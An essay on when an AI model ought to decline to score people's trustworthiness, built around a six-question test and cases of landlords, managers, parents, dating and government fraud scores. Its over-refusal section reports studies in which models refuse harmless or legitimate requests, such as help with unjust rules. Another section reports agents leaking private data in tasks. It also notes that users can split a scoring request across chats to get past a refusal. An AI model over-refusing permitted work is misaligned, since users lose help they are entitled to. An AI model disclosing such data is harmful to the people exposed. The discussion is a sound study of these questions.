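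A language model that predicts one thing about people well may predict another badly. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) found that the quality of models' predictions about individuals varied greatly, even between tasks that used the same dataset. A landlord therefore can't assume that a model which is fairly good at predicting loan repayment will also be good at predicting damage to a flat.

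No known study has compared a model's ratings of people's general trustworthiness with how those people later behaved, though one may exist, perhaps in research on job performance. People who ask an assistant for such a rating currently have no good evidence that it predicts anything. Even structured interviews, which researchers have studied for decades, leave most of the variation in job performance unexplained.

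Researchers could test a model's ratings of people on a narrow question, such as whether tenants will pay their rent. They could have the model rate tenants at the start of their leases, hide the ratings from landlords so that the ratings didn't affect how tenants were treated, and compare them with rent payments a year later. They could also check whether the model did better than a simple rule based on income and rent history. Ratings of general trustworthiness, like ratings of loyalty at work, would be much harder to test because there is no agreed outcome to check them against.

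## Which requests should an assistant decline, and what can it offer instead?

An assistant should decline to score someone's general trustworthiness when the person could lose a home, a job or something else important because of the score. It can help with most narrower requests, such as checking an applicant's income or looking for gaps in a reference. One reason to decline general scores is that nobody has shown that they predict anything. Even an accurate score might use data from a part of life unrelated to the decision, or leave the person no chance to respond.

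### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is the theory that information about people should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. Nissenbaum (2004) used it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with watching people in public, where they aren't keeping anything secret.

The theory doesn't equate privacy with secrecy. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives tenants' finances as an example of an appropriate flow of information, because building owners expect to see them. She describes any flow by five features: the person the information is about, its sender, its recipient, its type, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality or consent.

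The fact that anyone can open a photograph doesn't make it fair to use it for choosing tenants. Suppose an applicant posts one from a hospital bed. The subject, the sender and the type of information are the same whether her friends or a landlord open it, but the landlord is deciding whether she gets a flat. The exchange also stops being mutual, since her friends post about their own lives and the landlord doesn't. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about video cameras, which film people who can't see who is watching them.

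A new flow of information can still be justified. Nissenbaum would judge it by the interests of everyone affected, by wider values such as fairness and freedom, and by the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear that the wrong people will see their records may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their health and can spread disease. Similarly, staff who know that an assistant scores their messages for loyalty have a reason to stop mentioning problems their employer needs to hear about.

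One objection is that the theory favours whatever people already do. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, and she accepts that critics may call this naive, since some practices are established only because they suit the powerful. She hopes the later steps will expose those cases. American landlords, for example, normally see eviction filings, including ones that courts dismissed.

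In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis objects that the theory's contexts and values are both too vague. Supporters have compared a search engine to a library, which suggests that searches deserve strong protection. Google could reply that its users are customers, or even products offered to advertisers. Diamantis expects the richer and more persistent side to win such arguments in court, and its practices to gradually become the new norm. He doesn't claim that any rival theory would do better.

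An assistant hears only the user's account of why information is relevant. A landlord could say that sharing a building takes good character, so everything about an applicant's character is relevant. The assistant therefore needs a fairly strict rule. It should treat data as relevant only if the data records how the person being scored behaved in the same kind of dealing, or if that person supplied it for this decision. The landlord could then use an applicant's rent receipts, which meet both conditions, but not their holiday photographs, which meet neither.

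Current models don't reliably keep contexts apart. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that could see a user's simulated messages, calendar, shopping and other personal apps. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the list of office supplies, and the agent includes personal items from the same shopping list. Twelve agents disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the 117 scenarios. The rate was 14% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had searched for scenarios likely to cause mistakes, so agents probably do better in ordinary use.

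Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, also found that simulated characters played by language models gave private information to people whether or not they had a right to it. Both studies were about sharing information, not judging people, but an agent that can't keep personal shopping out of a work message may also struggle to ignore an applicant's divorce. Removing unrelated data before the model sees it is safer than telling the model to disregard it.

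### Notice and a chance to respond

In American law, due process requires the government to tell people about a decision against them and let them challenge it. Citron and Pasquale (2014), in *The Scored Society*, argue that people scored by companies need similar protection. They want at least "a meaningful form of notice and a chance to challenge" scores that make it harder to get credit, jobs, housing and other important opportunities. *Big Data and Due Process* makes a similar case for people whom organisations secretly judge using large collections of data.

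Citron and Pasquale describe CompuCredit, a card company that the FTC took to court in 2008. Its undisclosed scoring model penalised customers for using their cards to pay for marriage counselling, therapy or tyre repairs. A customer could have explained that the counselling was going well, or that a punctured tyre had nothing to do with debt, but only if they knew the company was counting these purchases against them.

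*The Scored Society* proposes keeping a permanent record of the inferences behind each score so that the person can find mistakes. It also proposes letting people test how changes would affect their score, as Canada did when it let would-be immigrants enter their details into an online test. An assistant that replies "6 out of 10" leaves no record of its inferences. If it instead checks an applicant against written criteria, the record consists of the rule, the applicant's figure and the result.

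Companies object that people would cheat if they knew how a score worked. Citron and Pasquale accept this for incidental signs. If everyone learned that the ideal number of credit accounts was four, people desperate for a loan would open or close accounts to reach it. But they think the signals used in credit scoring, such as paying every bill on time for two years, are generally hard to fake. To protect trade secrets, they suggest letting neutral experts examine the system in confidence.

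A more practical objection is that many people won't use these rights. In the FTC's follow-up study of credit reports, half of the people who still thought their reports were wrong planned to give up. Appeals also take time, and a parent choosing between two babysitters can't be expected to run a complaints procedure. The duty to explain should therefore be greater when the stakes are higher.

Notice also can't rescue a score as vague as Predictim's rating for a "bad attitude", because it gives the babysitter no fact to dispute.

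### Six questions, in order

The test below is an attempt to combine these two arguments with the evidence on what scores can predict. No law or AI developer has adopted it, and a request that passes it could still break the AI Act, credit reporting law or a developer's policy.

| Question | Help | Help under conditions | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Could the answer affect a real person? | No, so the other questions don't apply | Yes, so go on to question 2 | – |
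| 2. What does the score rate? | A fact or a specific outcome | Something vague that the user can make specific | General character, trustworthiness or loyalty |
| 3. Does the data belong to the context of the decision? | Yes | Some of it does, and the user can leave out the rest | No |
| 4. Does the person know, and can they object? | Yes | Not yet, but the user can tell them before deciding | No, and the user wants to keep it that way |
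| 5. Is the consequence proportionate? | Yes | It would be if the user took a milder step first | No |
| 6. Does an accountable human decide? | Yes | Not yet, but the user can add a proper review | No |

The assistant should help freely if every answer about a real person is in the "Help" column. If some answers are in the "conditions" column, it should say what needs to change and help on that basis. If any answer is in the last column, it should decline unless the user changes the request.

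The order matters because an assistant can usually answer the first three questions from the request and the data. The other three depend mostly on what the user says. An assistant can therefore narrow or decline many bad requests without deciding whether the user is telling the truth.

The test is meant for decisions with serious consequences. People don't owe each other an appeals process for private choices, such as whom to invite to dinner. If someone asks whether an old friend is trustworthy, the assistant can discuss what the friend has done and give an honest opinion about it.

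The fourth question also needs an exception for cases where a warning would defeat a legitimate purpose, such as catching a thief or staying safe. In those cases, the person who wasn't warned should normally get a chance to respond before anything lasting happens to them.

### The landlord, the manager, the marketplace and the parent

If a landlord asks an assistant to rank six applicants by trustworthiness from their social media, the assistant should decline, because the request is about general character and the applicants wrote their posts for people other than the landlord. The assistant should decline even if the landlord has told the applicants about the ranking.

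A useful reply would explain that posts are a poor guide to who pays the rent, then ask what the rent is and what income the landlord requires. The assistant can turn the answers into written criteria, check the figures applicants have supplied and list any missing documents. The landlord should tell the applicants how AI is involved and make the decision personally. If four of the six meet the criteria, the landlord could offer the flat to whichever of them applied first, without needing to rank them.

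An assistant should also refuse a manager who wants staff ranked by loyalty based on their work messages, since there is no agreed outcome to check a loyalty score against. Although the messages come from work, employees wrote them to colleagues, and the manager has power over their pay.

The manager probably has a more specific worry, and the assistant should ask about it. If people keep resigning, the assistant can write an anonymous survey or compare salaries with those for similar jobs. If someone has leaked a price list, it can help plan an investigation limited to the people who had the file. For a promotion, it can write a structured interview.

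The assistant can help build the marketplace's fraud score, under certain conditions, because the score predicts a specific outcome from activity on the same site. Most importantly, a high score should lead to a closer look, and perhaps a short delay in payment, because even a fairly accurate score can flag more honest sellers than fraudsters. A staff member who can overrule the score should decide whether to close an account. The assistant can also write a notice telling sellers which orders caused the problem. If the marketplace later wants to add sellers' social media posts, the assistant should decline that part and keep helping with the rest.

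The assistant can help the parent without setting conditions, because the babysitter supplied the two references for this purpose and only one job depends on them. It can point out that one reference has no dates, or praises the babysitter's cooking without mentioning children, and suggest phoning both referees. It should add that it can't tell whether a reference is genuine. It could also write a few interview questions, such as what the babysitter would do if the child choked.

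### Code for a scoring system

When someone asks for code, the assistant may never see the people the code will affect, and there may be thousands of them. Citron (2008) argues in *Technological Due Process* that programmers inevitably alter rules when they turn them into code, and that the public, elected officials and courts can't review these changes.

Suppose a letting agent asks for code that rejects anyone earning less than three times the rent. The flat costs $2,000 a month, but an applicant with a housing voucher would pay only $540 of it. She would need to earn $6,000 a month if the code uses the full rent, but only $1,620 if it uses her share. The assistant should point out this choice and ask the agent which figure to use, because silently picking one could decide whether she can live there.

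The assistant should apply the test to the system's intended use. General tools, such as a function that fits a statistical model, are fine. A loan scorecard that uses financial records is also fine if the lender tests it against real repayments and can give reasons for refusals. The assistant should decline to write software that collects strangers' posts and gives letting agents a "trust score". It could offer to build a tool that checks applicants against published criteria, records why any applicant failed and lets them send a correction.

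Someone could still assemble a forbidden scoring system from general tools. Refusing to write any code that might be part of one would block a huge amount of ordinary work, so the assistant should consider the user's stated purpose and details such as the names of the inputs.

### A request in harmless-looking pieces

A landlord could ask an assistant to summarise each applicant's posts, then mark each summary as positive or negative, then count the marks, and finally sort the names. None of these requests mentions trustworthiness, but together they produce the ranking that the assistant should have declined to make.

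Nissenbaum compares this kind of inference to a food chain, in which new information is derived from simpler information below it. She retells a story about a party where a priest mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. A guest then arrives and says he was the first person to confess to the priest. Neither remark alone reveals that the guest is a murderer, but anyone who hears both can infer it. The question is whether the norms that covered the separate facts also permit the conclusion.

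The assistant should judge related requests by their combined result. It needn't treat every request for a summary as suspicious, because most people who ask for one don't plan to score anyone. The landlord's purpose becomes fairly clear with the request for positive and negative marks. The assistant should stop there, explain why, and offer to summarise the documents that the applicants sent with their applications.

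This works only within one conversation. If the landlord uses a new chat for each step, the assistant may be unable to connect them. The developer or operator can look for patterns across an account, but that means monitoring users more closely, which reduces their privacy. Some people will get their ranking by splitting the steps across chats, though they'll have to do part of the work themselves.

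### Checking a date for safety

A woman is meeting a man from a dating app and asks an assistant to check whether he is safe. He doesn't know about the check, and telling him could put her at risk. But the worst likely consequence for him is a cancelled date, and she may be protecting herself from violence. The exception to the fourth question fits this case well.

When a woman asks about a man she plans to meet, the assistant should help with specific questions. It can check whether his name, photographs and stated job are consistent, and look for public records of violence where the law allows. It should warn her that a matching record may belong to someone else with the same name, and that finding nothing doesn't mean he is safe. It can also suggest that she meet him in a public place, arrange her own way home and tell a friend where she'll be, which is useful whatever the search finds.

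If a woman is deciding whether to meet a date for coffee, a trustworthiness score would do more harm than good, because a high score might make her less careful. The assistant should decline to give one. It should also decline to find his home address, his daily routine or details of his former partners' lives. She doesn't need these to make her decision, and a stalker posing as a nervous date would ask for the same things. If he has already threatened her, the assistant should help her record what happened and contact the police or a support service.

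### A government client with legal authority

Suppose a city's benefits office asks for help with a fraud score and points to a law that authorises it. The law establishes who may make the decision, but it doesn't make the data relevant or the penalty proportionate. A Dutch court ruled against SyRI even though a law authorised it.

Governments should arguably meet a higher standard than businesses, because residents can't go elsewhere for their benefits. Citron and Pasquale describe automated systems in the United States that cut or ended people's benefits without explanation. The explanations were missing largely because the developers hadn't designed the systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision.

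The assistant could help the benefits office flag claims using relevant benefit records, as long as the officials who check them can see why each claim was flagged. It could also suggest comparing the flagged claims with a random sample, which Rotterdam never did. It should decline to help the city score residents on petitions, protests or general good behaviour, even if a local law allows this. It could instead offer to draft rules for a specific problem, such as illegal dumping, with a fixed fine and a right of appeal.

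There is a serious argument against letting an AI company veto an elected government's decisions. This is a good reason to keep refusals narrow and explain them openly, so that officials can disagree or use another supplier. But permission to use a score doesn't oblige every company to produce it. The argument is also weaker when the score would punish people for petitioning or protesting, since these are ways of holding the government to account.

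### Refusing too much

A model that applies the test badly could refuse ordinary requests. Researchers call this over-refusal and usually measure it with harmless prompts that look dangerous. One set, XSTest, includes a question about Harry Potter's criminal history.

The rate of over-refusal depends on the prompts. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six recent models about 7,000 prompts from public test sets, excluding those classed as harmful. The models answered nearly all the prompts in the older over-refusal sets but refused about one in ten overall. Some of the prompts were on controversial topics, so not every refusal was a mistake.

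Safer models have also tended to refuse more harmless requests. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites an earlier study of 32 models in which the correlation between safety and over-refusal was 0.89. The relationship may have changed since, but the result suggests that developers have often made models safer partly by making them more cautious about everything.

Pattison and colleagues studied a less obvious kind of over-refusal. They wrote requests for help getting round rules that were unjust or absurd, came from someone with no right to impose them, or deserved an exception. One example is a housing policy that discriminates against families. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In 57.5% of cases, they discussed what was wrong with the rule, but often still didn't help.

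The requests were designed to involve evading a rule, and some of the models might have helped with a formal complaint. But the same habit would undermine the six questions. A model could recognize that a landlord's data is relevant and that the applicants know about the check, and still refuse because the request involves ranking people.

### How to decline

The wording of a refusal strongly affects how people react. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 Americans rate chatbot answers to borderline questions. Each participant was given an innocent or harmful reason for asking, but this made little difference to their ratings compared with the kind of answer. A flat "I can't answer that" got the worst ratings. The best-liked refusal gave general information without any detail someone could act on, and it cut the negative reaction by more than half compared with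 a flat refusal.

An assistant shouldn't simply copy the most popular style, because Zheng and colleagues designed those answers to be vague and look cooperative without admitting that they were refusals. A landlord who got a few mild, general remarks about each applicant could easily mistake them for an assessment. The assistant is more honest if it says which part of the request it won't do and then does the rest properly. Refusals that gave a reason also did better than flat ones, and participants found them more transparent.

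When an assistant declines, it should give a reason related to the task, without lecturing. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as the request being harmful or illegal. While 55% offered to help with something else, only 39% included useful alternative help.

Moral criticism may be fair when someone asks how to injure a person, as some of those users did, but most landlords are only trying to avoid losing money. Telling landlords "these posts can't show who will pay the rent" gives them a reason they can use, while "it's wrong to judge people" is insulting and untrue. The assistant should also start on the alternative in the same reply where it can, by drafting the criteria or the interview questions.

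### Objections to declining

**Users may turn to worse tools.** A landlord who gets a refusal can try another model, buy an untested score or rely on a gut feeling. No known study has tracked what such users do next. But participants in Zheng and colleagues' study were less willing to use a chatbot again after a flat refusal, and some American employers who lost access to credit reports switched to other methods that hurt Black applicants. Declining could therefore do harm if the assistant offers nothing else.

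This objection is a better argument for offering good alternatives than for supplying the score. Landlords in So's experiment gave risk scores a lot of weight, so an assistant's number could make a gut feeling look like evidence. The objection is stronger when the assistant could offer a narrow prediction that someone has tested and found to be better than the user's own judgment, and the test generally allows the assistant to help then.

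**The assistant can't check what users tell it.** The landlord can claim that all six applicants agreed to the ranking, or that they are characters in a novel. An assistant should generally believe ordinary claims, because most users are honest and constant suspicion would make it unpleasant to use. It can also build the conditions into its work, for example by adding a notice for applicants to the criteria it drafts. An honest landlord then has the notice ready, and anyone who wants to leave it out has to delete it.

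A lie about consent matters less for the ranking itself, because the posts would be irrelevant even with consent. The claim that the request is for a novel is harder to deal with, but six links to real accounts make it implausible. An operator can do more than an assistant, for instance by having applicants upload their own documents to a screening site.

**Consent under pressure means little.** Someone who urgently needs a flat may agree to terms they would otherwise refuse. Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that people asked for consent can't understand all the facts they would need to make a real choice. For example, an applicant who shares her posts can't know what a model will infer from them.

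Consent alone therefore doesn't satisfy the six questions. Applicants can't make irrelevant data relevant by agreeing to its use. Where the data is relevant, the assistant can ask what happens to applicants who refuse. Their consent means very little if refusing ends the application, but it is meaningful if they can send payslips instead of giving access to their bank accounts.

A good objection to a blanket ban on judging people is that it would be useless and paternalistic. People have to decide whom to trust every day, and an assistant that avoided the subject would fail them when they most need a second opinion. The objection has less force against declining to rank tenants, because paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and this refusal protects the applicants.

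When the main risk is to the user, the assistant should be frank. Suppose a man has spent two months messaging a woman he has never met. She has cancelled every video call and now wants $3,000 for a hospital bill. He asks whether he can trust her. The assistant should tell him that this looks very much like a romance scam and that he shouldn't send the money.
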